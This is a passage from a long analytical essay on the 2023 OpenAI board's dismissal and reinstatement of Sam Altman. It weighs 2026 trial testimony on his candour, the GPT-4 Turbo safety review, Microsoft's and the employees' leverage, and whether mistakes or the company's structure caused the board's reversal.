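Toner also said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, the company's venture fund, although he "constantly" claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI answered that it had temporarily put the fund in his name because that was the quickest way to start it, and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in it. By April 2024 he no longer owned it.

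Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, which is a narrower claim than having no financial interest. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he confirmed during the trial that he holds an indirect interest through Y Combinator. The distinction mattered to the board because OpenAI's rules kept directors with stakes out of some votes, so the other directors needed to know about any interest of his, even one that turned out to be harmless. But the allegation depends on what Altman told them in private, which no public document records.

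#### Safety processes and GPT-4 Turbo

Toner's most serious charge was that Altman had given the board inaccurate information "on multiple occasions" about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. She said this made it "basically impossible" for the directors to know how well those processes were working or what might need to change. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)* reproduces this part of the interview. Toner had received the information herself, but she gave no examples, so outsiders could not check the charge in 2024.

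Murati gave a related example in testimony in 2026, although it mainly concerns what Altman told her. She testified that he had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The model was evidently GPT-4 Turbo, an update to OpenAI's best model at the time, since Sutskever's memo described the same dispute. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, and found that he and Altman had told her different things. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB, according to a news report reposted by techyes (2026).

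Murati's first-hand evidence contradicts Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, who contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. If Murati is right, the model was reviewed and the alleged wrong was a false statement to a colleague. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB or whether Altman had opposed it. He had once thought he knew, but only second-hand. McCauley also testified that Altman had been dishonest about the model's launch. Altman does not appear to have answered this allegation specifically, and he may have misunderstood Kwon.

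#### The effort to remove Toner

In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published a paper through CSET, her research centre at Georgetown, about how policymakers can reveal and assess intentions in AI. It compared Anthropic's approach to safety favourably with OpenAI's. The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman confronted Toner about harming OpenAI with such public criticism, and then approached other directors about removing her.

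Altman had a reasonable complaint, since companies do not expect their directors to praise a competitor at their expense. Sutskever discussed Toner's removal with him and supported it at one point. The allegation concerns what Altman said while seeking support for it. The New York Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that he told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner to go, and that McCauley called this "absolutely false" when they asked her. The Wall Street Journal reported more mildly that he "left a misleading perception" of another director's view. Toner said in her podcast interview that he had lied. He was not trying to persuade her, so she probably learned about those conversations from the other directors.

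A false report about McCauley's opinion would have mattered because removing Toner from the six-member board took four votes, and McCauley's would have been the fourth, after Altman's, Brockman's and Sutskever's. If a friend of Altman's had then filled the empty seat, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley could not have dismissed Altman by themselves. *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks*, a blog post about the interview, argues that lying to directors in order to change the board's membership would be sufficient grounds for dismissal. That seems right, because a board cannot supervise a chief executive who can choose its members by deceiving it. But the directors have not published the notes they compared on their conversations, and without them it is hard to distinguish a lie from an exaggeration or a misunderstanding.

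### How much the testimony adds

The sworn evidence makes it harder to treat most of this as Toner's word against Altman's, as an outsider could in 2024. McCauley told the jury that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She grouped their concerns as resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that she also thought his conduct had spread to others. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to the board.

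Both women had lost their seats when Altman returned, so they had reason to defend their decision. Sutskever had reasons not to. He still held a financial interest in OpenAI that had grown in value since he left, and he believed that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He had also publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. Yet he confirmed under oath that he had believed what he wrote about Altman. The directors therefore probably did not invent their distrust afterwards, although they could still have been mistaken.

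Murati is the most useful witness because she criticised Altman without supporting his dismissal. Asked whether he had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she replied, "Not always." She also said that he undermined her, pitted executives against one another, and would tell one person one thing and another the opposite. But she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller explanation of their decision.

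This evidence partly resolves an older dispute. Toner said in 2024 that two executives had told the board in October 2023 about "psychological abuse" by Altman, provided screenshots, and said he was not the right person to lead OpenAI to AGI. Press reports identified them as Murati and Sutskever. Murati's lawyer said it was "flat wrong" that she had approached the board to get Altman fired. Murati said she had only given feedback when directors asked for it, and that Altman already knew all of it. Sutskever's lawyer called the claim that he had approached the board "categorically false".

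Later testimony undercuts Sutskever's denial. He testified that he discussed Altman with the outside directors and wanted them to dismiss Altman, and Toner testified that the process started when Sutskever contacted her. Murati's denial is compatible with much of Toner's account, since Murati could have supplied evidence of Altman's dishonesty without wanting him dismissed. But she and Toner still disagree about whether Murati told the directors that Altman was the wrong person for the job.

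### Whether it was a struggle for power

Altman told the jury that the dismissal was an "incredible betrayal" and that the board had offered little justification, according to Quartz (2026). McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

Some of Sutskever's testimony fits that description, since he had waited for a board that might vote Altman out. His memo included a grievance about how Altman had dealt with him and Pachocki, so he was a party to some of the disputes he was reporting to the board. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes a year spent collecting evidence for the directors. In his deposition, though, Sutskever said that he gathered the screenshots after one or more of the outside directors had asked for them, and that "planning"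 was the wrong word for the earlier period.

The merger talks with Anthropic could also suggest a struggle between factions, but they took place after the dismissal, when the directors needed someone to run a company whose leaders were in revolt. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea, that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that he remembered Toner as the most supportive. In a statement quoted by Marketing AI Institute, Toner denied having arranged the call and disputed his recollection that the others favoured a merger.

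The directors probably did not dismiss Altman to gain power for themselves. None of them took his job, which they gave first to Murati, who wanted him to stay, and then to Shear, an outsider. Sutskever, the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI, supported Altman again within days. Ambition and resentment may have affected Sutskever's judgement, but they do not explain why three outside directors with little to gain agreed with him.

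The dispute about Altman's honesty was also partly a dispute about who was in charge, as easily happens between a board and its chief executive. Toner and McCauley complained in part that Altman resisted oversight, and he allegedly tried to remove Toner, which would have changed who oversaw him.

### The WilmerHale review

The new board's inquiry could have settled much of this. OpenAI (2023) announced that a committee of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers would oversee it, and they hired WilmerHale on 8 December. The lawyers held dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. That was far more evidence than the public has seen, even after the trial. OpenAI published only its own summary of the findings, not the report.

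WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the dismissal. It also concluded that the directors' public statement about Altman's lack of candour "accurately recounted" their decision and reasons. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). These findings are strong evidence that the directors did not use candour as a pretext. The lawyers did fault the process, including the lack of a full inquiry before the vote.

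The summary does not settle whether the distrust was justified, because it contains no finding on whether Altman lied. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". That leaves open whether his conduct was a good reason to remove him. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* suggests that the phrase probably means the board had no legal obligation to remove him, and that law firms usually leave the wider judgement to the client.

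The lawyers' client was a board created by the agreement that brought Altman back. OpenAI's staff had named Taylor as an acceptable director in the letter demanding Altman's return, although the old directors had also asked him and Summers to serve. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt either man's independence. The two men read the findings and kept Altman, which would be surprising if the lawyers had documented something egregious. But they knew that nearly all the staff had threatened to leave over his dismissal, so their decision does not reliably show whether he had been honest.

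Taylor and Summers, the two new directors, drew a broader conclusion in The Economist in May 2024, writing that the review had rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern "necessitated" replacing Altman. They also wrote that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found him "highly forthcoming". They were replying to an article in the magazine by Toner and McCauley, who accused Altman of fostering a "toxic culture of lying", according to The Decoder. In a separate statement, reported in Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*, Taylor expressed disappointment that Toner kept returning to the subject and noted that more than 95 per cent of employees had asked for Altman's return.

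None of this answers the main charge. The published finding was that worries about products had not led the old directors to act. It does not show that Altman's accounts of safety processes were accurate, which Toner had questioned. His openness with Taylor and Summers is relevant, but he had just lost his job over a lack of candour, so he had good reason to be more careful with them than with their predecessors. The employees' support was evidence of what they wanted, but most of them could not have known what he told directors in private.

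### Why candour matters for safety

Taylor and Summers treated trust and safety as separate subjects, but Toner and McCauley thought that safety depended on trust. An outside director does not train or test models herself, so she learns from management what a model can do, which checks it has passed and what could go wrong. If she cannot rely on those accounts, she learns very little from a report that a release is safe, because she might have received the same report about an unsafe one. She may not find out whether the release was safe until after it happens. A chief executive who persistently misleads the board can therefore defeat its oversight of safety even if every product so far has been harmless.

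The directors had the outline of this argument from the start. In their statement on the day of the dismissal, quoted in Fortune (2023), they said Altman's lack of candour was hindering the board's "ability to exercise its responsibilities". McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that she expected the stakes to become much higher. According to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*, Sutskever had called Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI".

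David Schizer, the Columbia law professor, applied the same reasoning to GPT-4 Turbo. He told the jury that if Altman had skipped the review and lied about whether the model needed one, a board could not accept that conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, and his assumption that Altman skipped the review conflicts with Murati's testimony, but the principle does not depend on that assumption. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, made a similar point about Microsoft's release of a version of GPT-4 in India before the DSB had evaluated it. She thought that the model posed little risk but that OpenAI needed to set good precedents before its technology became more powerful, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

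This argument has limits. Directors can get information from people other than the chief executive, as OpenAI's did when they spoke to Murati and Sutskever. The directors could also have asked for written reports from the DSB or hired outside auditors. In the GPT-4 Turbo case, by Murati's account, one executive noticed a false statement and the safety review still took place. Evasions also can't all count as threats to safety, because few chief executives would meet that standard. The argument holds only if the deception is persistent and concerns things the board has to know. The public evidence for persistence is fairly strong, because several people who worked closely with Altman described the same habit. The evidence that he misled the board itself about safety is weaker, because it still rests mainly on the word of Toner and McCauley, with few details that an outsider can check.

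On this evidence, the directors most likely dismissed Altman because they no longer believed him. The struggle over Toner's seat made the distrust worse, and their concern about future AI systems made it harder to tolerate. The testimony, the memo and the WilmerHale findings contain no sign of a decision to halt a model or slow the research, which an attempt by effective altruists to stop AI would have involved. Effective altruism may still have influenced Toner and McCauley. People who expect AI to become extremely dangerous have more reason than most to insist on accurate information from the person building it, and they may be more willing to dismiss him when they think they are not getting it.

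## Legal control and effective control

The four directors had legal control of OpenAI when they dismissed Altman, meaning the right under its bylaws and the law to make decisions such as dismissing a chief executive. They did not have effective control, the ability to make such a decision last when staff, investors and partners oppose it.

The directors kept their legal control until they gave it up in the settlement, and Altman could not have returned without their agreement. But although they could fire him, they could not make engineers work for his successor. California law voids most agreements not to join a competitor, so OpenAI's researchers could resign and start at Microsoft within days. If they had left, the nonprofit would still have controlled the models, the name and the contracts, but hardly anyone would have remained who knew how to run the models or build better ones.

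### How far the directors' votes reached

Legal control belongs to a majority of the board, not to a director in the minority. Sutskever waited a year or more for a majority that was not friendly to Altman, and until then he had a seat and a vote but could not remove Altman as chief executive. His chance came when three directors left in 2023. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he could not remember exactly who they were or why they had left, so he seems unlikely to have arranged their departures.

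The directors also lacked full authority over the company's decisions. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, reports that Microsoft's first investment in 2019 gave it approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions required the consent of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent.

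GeekWire's list of major decisions that required Microsoft's approval does not include the choice of chief executive. The board could therefore dismiss Altman without asking Microsoft, but it probably needed Microsoft's approval to merge the business with another company or close it down. Those terms date from 2019, and later investments may have changed the percentages. But a Microsoft executive testified that the approval rights covered OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, so Microsoft very likely had them during the crisis too.

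### The staff and the share sale

In November 2023, many OpenAI employees held stakes in the company and expected to have a chance to sell part of them. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a tender offer, in which an investor buys shares from existing holders at a set price. The offer valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so a 0.01% stake would have been worth $8.6 million on paper. Employees of a private company cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange, so a tender offer may be their only way to turn years of pay into cash.

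The dismissal put the sale of employee shares to Thrive at risk. Thrive had not yet bought the shares, so it could lower its price or withdraw after OpenAI lost its chief executive and its president on the same day, and the directors could not force it to buy. For employees with shares, bringing Altman back was therefore also the most obvious way to save the sale, which Thrive reportedly went ahead with after he returned.

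Almost all the staff with shares had a large financial incentive to sign the letter to the board, but they also had other reasons. The directors had given them no example of what Altman had done wrong, and many employees had worked for him for years. Sutskever, who also had equity, testified that on the Saturday after the dismissal he was not worried about losing it. Nobody has found a way to tell how many people would have signed if no share sale had been at risk.

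Social pressure probably added signatures as well. According to Field, hundreds of employees joined an online campaign in which they posted hearts for Altman and the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Once 745 of 770 employees had signed the letter, the remaining 25 or so could have felt exposed even if nobody had threatened them. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman, though she was describing other people's motives and had reason to discount their loyalty to him.

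According to Particle's *OpenAI Trial*, Murati testified that the staff, not Microsoft, had organised the petition. But Altman knew about it by the night of Sunday 19 November, when, in texts that Field describes, he asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want his "hand on agi". The letter could therefore have started among the staff and still have been part of Altman's negotiations by the time the directors received it.

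The employees' reaction surprised at least one of the directors. OpenAI's lawyer read Sutskever a sentence from a newspaper article that said he had expected the employees to cheer. Sutskever replied that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". He had worked with them for eight years, so the three outside directors are unlikely to have predicted the reaction any better.

### What Microsoft could do without a vote

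Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but it supplied the computers the company ran on, held a licence to its technology, and was rich enough to hire its entire staff.

The 2019 investment had given Microsoft exclusive rights to provide OpenAI's cloud computing. *Interim OpenAI CEO*, by Woo, Gardizy and colleagues, reported that Murati told a company-wide meeting on the day of the dismissal that relations with Microsoft were stable. It described Microsoft as the startup's biggest outside source of capital and computing power. Training a new model and answering ChatGPT users' questions both take enormous amounts of computing, so any successor to Altman would have needed Microsoft's help.

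That dependence had affected OpenAI's priorities before the crisis. According to Murati's deposition, the goal people at the company cited most often in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told her that OpenAI needed to reach it to keep Microsoft investing.

GeekWire's account of the weekend includes no threat by Microsoft to withhold computing power. Withholding it would also have hurt Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models in its office software and sold access to them through its cloud service. Fortune (2023) pointed out that if Altman's supporters left, OpenAI might be unable to meet its obligations to Microsoft, which could lose some of its investment.

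The licence made that risk easier to bear. In a podcast interview with the journalist Kara Swisher, Nadella said of OpenAI that "we are below them, above them and around them". When Musk's lawyer asked him about this at the trial, Nadella answered that he had been talking about the technology, and that if OpenAI imploded, Microsoft would still have a stake in the AI the two companies were developing. "It all just doesn't disappear," he said, adding, "We have agency," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

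Shivon Zilis, the former director, took the remark to describe complete control and called it "terrifying", according to live notes from the trial by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). The evidence does not support so strong a reading, since Microsoft could not prevent the dismissal and learned of it only minutes before Altman did. But even on Nadella's narrower reading, the licence weakened the board. The directors controlled the company that had made the models, but its largest customer could have kept using them without the company.

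Microsoft's most effective step was to offer jobs to OpenAI's staff. On the morning after the dismissal, Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". That evening, Nadella forwarded Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who had the papers ready for a new subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc. and could file them as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition Microsoft's estimate that hiring the OpenAI team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match the employees' pay and the shares that OpenAI had promised them but not yet handed over.

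Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to resign more credible because it gave them a good alternative. An OpenAI employee who left on her own would have risked her unvested shares, her colleagues and access to some of the world's largest computers. Microsoft was offering to replace most of that at once. The employees who signed did not need to know the $25 billion figure, because they knew from Nadella's public statement that Microsoft would employ Altman and Brockman and had room for other OpenAI staff.

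Nadella testified that carrying out the plan was "definitely not my preferred thing", and that the worst outcome would have been for these people to leave and join a competitor. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the jury. Only the directors could give him an intact OpenAI, so his preference for one gave them something to bargain with.

By Tuesday, Microsoft's executives were discussing who should sit on the nonprofit's new board. In a text thread with Altman, Smith and Nadella, Kevin Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. GeekWire reported from the trial that Nadella acknowledged objecting to Greene and to Bing Gordon, a long-time Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board. Larry Summers did join, although Smith had called him "too risky a proposition". Altman had answered that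 he would accept Summers and asked, "can you guys live with it?"

Nadella testified that Altman had started this discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Legally it could have, because only the existing directors could elect new ones. But those directors needed a settlement that Altman would accept, and Altman was asking Microsoft what it would accept. GeekWire called this a "shadow veto", which describes what happened to Greene and Gordon better than what happened to Summers. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he did not think safety was the problem.

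### Investors and Altman's friends

The venture capital firms had even fewer formal rights than Microsoft. Fortune named Khosla Ventures, Sequoia and Thrive as perhaps the biggest losers of the weekend, since they had put hundreds of millions of dollars into a company led by Altman. They could not vote him back in, but they could fund a new company under Altman and Brockman, and Fortune reported that they might have been ready to do so. That would have given the staff an alternative to joining Microsoft. Investors also reportedly drew up a list of possible replacements for the directors that included Bret Taylor.

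Altman had spent years running Y Combinator, where he met many technology founders and investors. Farrow and Marantz reported in the New Yorker that after his dismissal he went back to his house in San Francisco and planned his return with lawyers, former staff, the communications consultant Chris Lehane and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb. Lehane encouraged him to use social media. Chesky sent a journalist unfavourable information about the board. Altman repeatedly insisted that everyone who had voted against him should resign.

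None of these people had authority over OpenAI, but they gave Altman a public account of the dismissal that employees and reporters could repeat, while for days the directors offered almost nothing to counter it.

### Murati and the other executives

Three of the four directors did not work at OpenAI, so they needed its executives to carry out their decision, but the executives refused. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the episode, describes a meeting at which Murati and others told the directors that the whole executive team would quit unless they explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes.

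Murati helped bring about the dismissal and then helped reverse it. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from her. Toner testified that what Murati and Sutskever told the directors had materially advanced the board's own concerns. On Thursday night, the directors told Murati that she would be interim chief executive the next day. When she called Microsoft with the news on Friday, Scott thought she sounded "like she had been run over by a truck".

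By Sunday, Mira Murati was working against the board that had appointed her interim CEO. She told Satya Nadella that she would not sign a statement, apparently the one in which the board stood by its decision. She had rehired Altman, and she confirmed to him that D'Angelo knew. She also wrote that she was "hoping Satya can help undo this". On Monday, with her name first on the staff's letter, she asked Nadella for a public statement to bring the team together and keep OpenAI from losing researchers to "Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who had started his own AI company that year).

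Toner testified that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive", and had seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her own conversations with the directors had contributed to the decision to dismiss Altman. Murati had said she would not stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the dismissal. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and did not realize that she could have legitimized the dismissal herself.

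Murati has defended what she did. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust or been open about its reasons, as Robertson and colleagues noted. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she said OpenAI would probably have disintegrated if she had not acted quickly, and that she had been clear at every moment about what she needed to do, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026).

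That last claim is hard to reconcile with Toner's description of Murati as waiting, but otherwise the two women disagree mostly about who should have spoken first. Murati wanted the directors to explain themselves before she backed them, while they wanted her backing first because it would have persuaded people more than any explanation of their own.

Toner has a point, because Murati had seen Altman's conduct herself and most of the staff did not know that their interim chief executive had complained about it. Their letter objected to her replacement as well as to Altman's dismissal, so they evidently respected her. But she had never wanted Altman dismissed, and it was a lot to ask her to defend, at less than a day's notice, a decision she thought was wrong. Her support also would not have affected the share sale or Microsoft's offer. It might have kept some of the staff at OpenAI, but whether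 it would have kept enough of them is a guess.

### Why safety staff signed too

The directors had most reason to count on the OpenAI employees who worked on safety, but Rosie Campbell, who was one of them, signed the letter. According to Sarkari Forms, she testified that she signed only because she thought Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. She feared that without him, its employees would end up at Microsoft, where she expected safety to matter even less.

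She had grounds for the comparison, because Microsoft had released GPT-4 early in India and OpenAI at least had a nonprofit board with a duty to the mission. She was also not content with the settlement. Piedmont Exedra reported her concern that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left.

Campbell testified for Musk's side and was critical of OpenAI, so she had little reason to invent an excuse for supporting Altman. She is only one of about 745 people who signed, and nobody has published a survey of the others, but her reasoning would have applied to any safety researcher who expected most colleagues to leave. Staying behind in an empty company would have done nothing for safety, while signing offered a chance of keeping the staff under a nonprofit. A group of people could all sign for this reason even if every one of them would have preferred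 an OpenAI without Altman in which everyone stayed.

This makes the number of signatures a poor measure of confidence in Altman. Campbell, one of the 95 per cent Taylor later cited against Toner, signed because she preferred one bad outcome to a worse one.

### The directors' other options

On Sunday night the directors tried to stand by their decision and change only the person in charge. Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, reportedly turned down the job before Emmett Shear accepted it.

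Shear did not propose to slow OpenAI down. He posted that the board had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety" and that he was "not crazy enough to take this job without board support for commercializing" OpenAI's models (Fortune, 2023). He also planned an inquiry into the dismissal. This was close to what a worried employee might have wanted, but dozens of employees responded by announcing their resignations. By Tuesday, Shear was talking to the directors while Altman reported to Microsoft on the progress of a deal for his return.

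The directors had explored a merger with Anthropic over the weekend. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a call, and that a second call followed with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic. He remembered them "expressing their excitement" and describing practical challenges. According to The Information, the deal could have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI.

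Merging with Anthropic under Amodei would have given OpenAI a chief executive who had led its research and already ran a working AI company. Anthropic's leaders also shared the directors' concern about the dangers of the technology. But OpenAI's staff would have had to accept a rival as their chief executive a day or two after losing Altman. The plan also probably needed Microsoft's approval, because mergers were among the major decisions. Anthropic's backers included Amazon and Google, and Nadella did not want people associated with either company on OpenAI's board. Sutskever did not know what the practical obstacles were, but Microsoft was probably one of them.

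The remaining possibility was to refuse Altman and accept that OpenAI might collapse.

### Toner's remark about the company's destruction

When the executives warned the directors that OpenAI would not survive without Altman, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. The staff quoted this reply in their letter.

Toner does not deny saying something of the kind, but she disputes the impression it gave. By her account, a lawyer for the company had told her that the dismissal might bring OpenAI down and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately, and she was rejecting that argument. According to Fortune (2023), she still maintained afterwards that OpenAI's failure might "align with the mission", so she explained why she made the remark but did not withdraw the idea.

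The lawyer's argument was weaker than it must have sounded. If the directors' duties ran to the nonprofit and its charitable purposes, as Aprill and colleagues concluded, the directors had to protect the company's value only as a means to those purposes. A director could still breach her duty by ruining the charity's most valuable asset for no good reason, but she would not breach it just by staying on the board while the company was at risk.

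The remark made the directors harder to pressure in the negotiation, but it also made the loss of the company more likely. The executives were threatening the directors with that loss, and the threat has no force against someone who can accept it. Murati's text to Altman, that the directors did not care if everyone quit, suggests that for a while she believed they could. The staff heard the same remark as a statement that a director was prepared to see their employer destroyed, which must have made leaving, or threatening to leave, look more sensible to many of them.

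### An invented example of the choice

Some invented numbers can make the directors' decision clearer. Each number measures how good an outcome is for OpenAI's mission, as a director sees it.

| Outcome | Value for the mission |
|---|---|
| The board wins and the staff stay | 100 |
| Altman returns under a compromise board | 40 |
| The staff leave for Microsoft | 10 |

A director who accepts the settlement gets 40 for certain. If she refuses, she gets 100 if the staff stay and 10 if they leave. If the chance that they stay is p, refusing is worth 100p + 10(1 − p), or 10 + 90p, which is more than 40 only if p is greater than one third.

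Suppose that on Sunday she thinks there is an even chance that the staff would stay. Refusing is worth 55, so she should refuse. On Monday the letter arrives, signed by 97 per cent of the staff. She knows that signing takes little commitment and that some people sign to please their colleagues. She therefore estimates that the chance of a letter like this was 20 per cent if most of the staff would really stay, and 90 per cent if they would really go.

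Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, now gives the chance that they stay as 0.5 × 0.2 divided by (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 18 per cent. The value of refusing has fallen from 55 to about 26, so she should settle, even though her own values have not changed. A colleague who started out 70 per cent confident that the staff would stay would end up at about 34 per cent, almost exactly the point where the two choices are equal. Two directors with the same values who read the same letter could therefore reasonably disagree.

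Microsoft's offer affects the 20 and the 90 in the calculation. Employees who sign without another job to go to are more likely to be bluffing, so the letter is weaker evidence of what they will do. The actual directors refused to take Altman back on Sunday and agreed to take him back on Tuesday. The letter and Microsoft's public offer both came between those decisions.

The terms of the compromise also affect whether a director should hold out. If the directors can get one worth 55 instead of 40, she should hold out only if the chance that the staff stay is above one half. The directors improved the terms by keeping D'Angelo on the board, keeping Altman off it and obtaining an inquiry. They could do this because Altman and Microsoft also had something to lose if the talks failed.

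A director who rates the company's failure at 50 and Altman's return at 40 should refuse the settlement however likely the staff are to leave. Refusing gives her 100 if they stay and 50 if they go, and both are better than the 40 she gets by settling. Even a letter signed by every employee should not change her decision. A director with a less extreme view, who rates failure at 25, should still hold out if the chance that the staff stay is above 20 per cent.

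A director who thought Altman was dangerous had to consider where OpenAI's staff would go if the company failed. If they had scattered among universities, start-ups and a dozen competitors, the work might have slowed down, and the director could have preferred that to Altman's return. But Microsoft was offering to keep the team together, with Altman leading it and no nonprofit board above him. A director could agree with Toner that destroying the company might be consistent with its mission and still consider the move to Microsoft a very bad outcome.

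## Whether mistakes or the structure caused the reversal

People who have studied the crisis disagree about why the directors lost. Some think four inexperienced people mishandled a decision that a better-prepared board could have enforced. Others think no board could have enforced it while Microsoft supplied the computing power, investors supplied the money and the staff were free to leave together. Future directors can learn to avoid the mistakes, but that may not be enough if the structure was the cause.

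The argument that blames the directors needs three premises:

1. They prepared and announced the dismissal badly.
2. They could have done better at the time without losing their majority on the board.
3. If they had, enough of the staff, executives and partners would have accepted the decision for it to last.

### How the directors prepared

Even Sutskever, one of the four directors, thinks they prepared badly. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". That overstates the inexperience a little, since D'Angelo ran a company and sat on the board of another. But Laurie Yoler, an investor who has served on more than 25 boards, also thought the board needed a broader mix of experience. She told MacLellan (2023), in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, that any board has to know how to deal with big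 partners and employee issues. OpenAI's biggest partner and its employees did the most to defeat the directors.

The directors also relied heavily on one executive, Murati. Sutskever testified that he "fully believed" what she told him. His memo about Altman included a claim, based on her word alone, that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, and he never asked Brockman about it. He did not speak to Diane Yoon, although he wrote in the memo that she had been in meetings between Murati and Altman. He had suggested that the other directors talk to two more colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but did not know whether anyone had. When asked why he had not approached the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He has since come to see second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

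The outside directors did not do that investigation either. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) summarises Toner's testimony that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side, looked at the two men's personnel files, or asked for the views of Microsoft, other investors or customers. According to the summary published by OpenAI, WilmerHale similarly criticised the directors for acting on "an abridged timeframe", without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or hearing Altman's answer.

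OpenAI's staff did not know whom the directors had interviewed, so these omissions cannot have caused the revolt directly. But they left the directors with nothing that anyone else could check. The directors could offer only their own word, and they explained very little. If an outside lawyer had interviewed ten people and written a report, Murati or Nadella could have read it and decided whether to support its findings.

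The board announced Altman's dismissal on a Friday afternoon. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management scholar at Santa Clara University, told MacLellan that the timing gave employees no chance to have the conversations that might have reassured them, and that "it just looks fishy". Over the weekend, the company sent employees a statement that ruled out "malfeasance" and any problem with finances, safety or security, and blamed a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board. An employee who read the announcement and the statement would have concluded that the directors had dismissed a successful chief executive over a failure to communicate.

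WilmerHale also found that the directors thought dismissing Altman would ease OpenAI's internal management problems and did not expect it to destabilise the company. This may be the most damaging finding about their competence. If they expected no resistance, they had no reason to line up a willing successor, brief the largest partner or write down their reasons for the staff.

### The directors' defence

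Toner answers most of these criticisms by saying that Altman would have blocked a slower process. In the interview reproduced in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she said it was clear to all four that if Altman had any inkling of their plan, "he would pull out all the stops" to undermine the board before it could fire him. So they told almost nobody except their lawyers.

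The vote count supports her. The four directors needed all four votes, so Altman could have kept his job by changing one director's mind. Sutskever, who had at one point supported removing Toner, changed sides within three days of the dismissal. If the directors had spent November interviewing executives, one of them would probably have told Altman, and the majority might not have lasted until a vote.

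But Toner's defence justifies secrecy only before the vote. Altman knew from noon on Friday, so keeping the reasons from the staff and Microsoft no longer protected anything. It is also hard to reconcile her defence with WilmerHale's finding about what the directors expected. If they thought Altman would do everything in his power to prevent his dismissal, they should have expected him to do the same to reverse it.

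As a middle course, the four directors could have removed Altman and Brockman from the board, which the bylaws let them do without notice by signing a document. They could then have put Altman on leave, hired a law firm, heard his side and made a final decision some weeks later. Altman could not have voted against this once he was off the board. He could still have rallied the staff, but waiting for an inquiry is easier for employees to accept than permanently losing a chief executive they liked. Shear proposed an inquiry when he took over as chief executive, but by then the dismissal had already turned the staff against the board.

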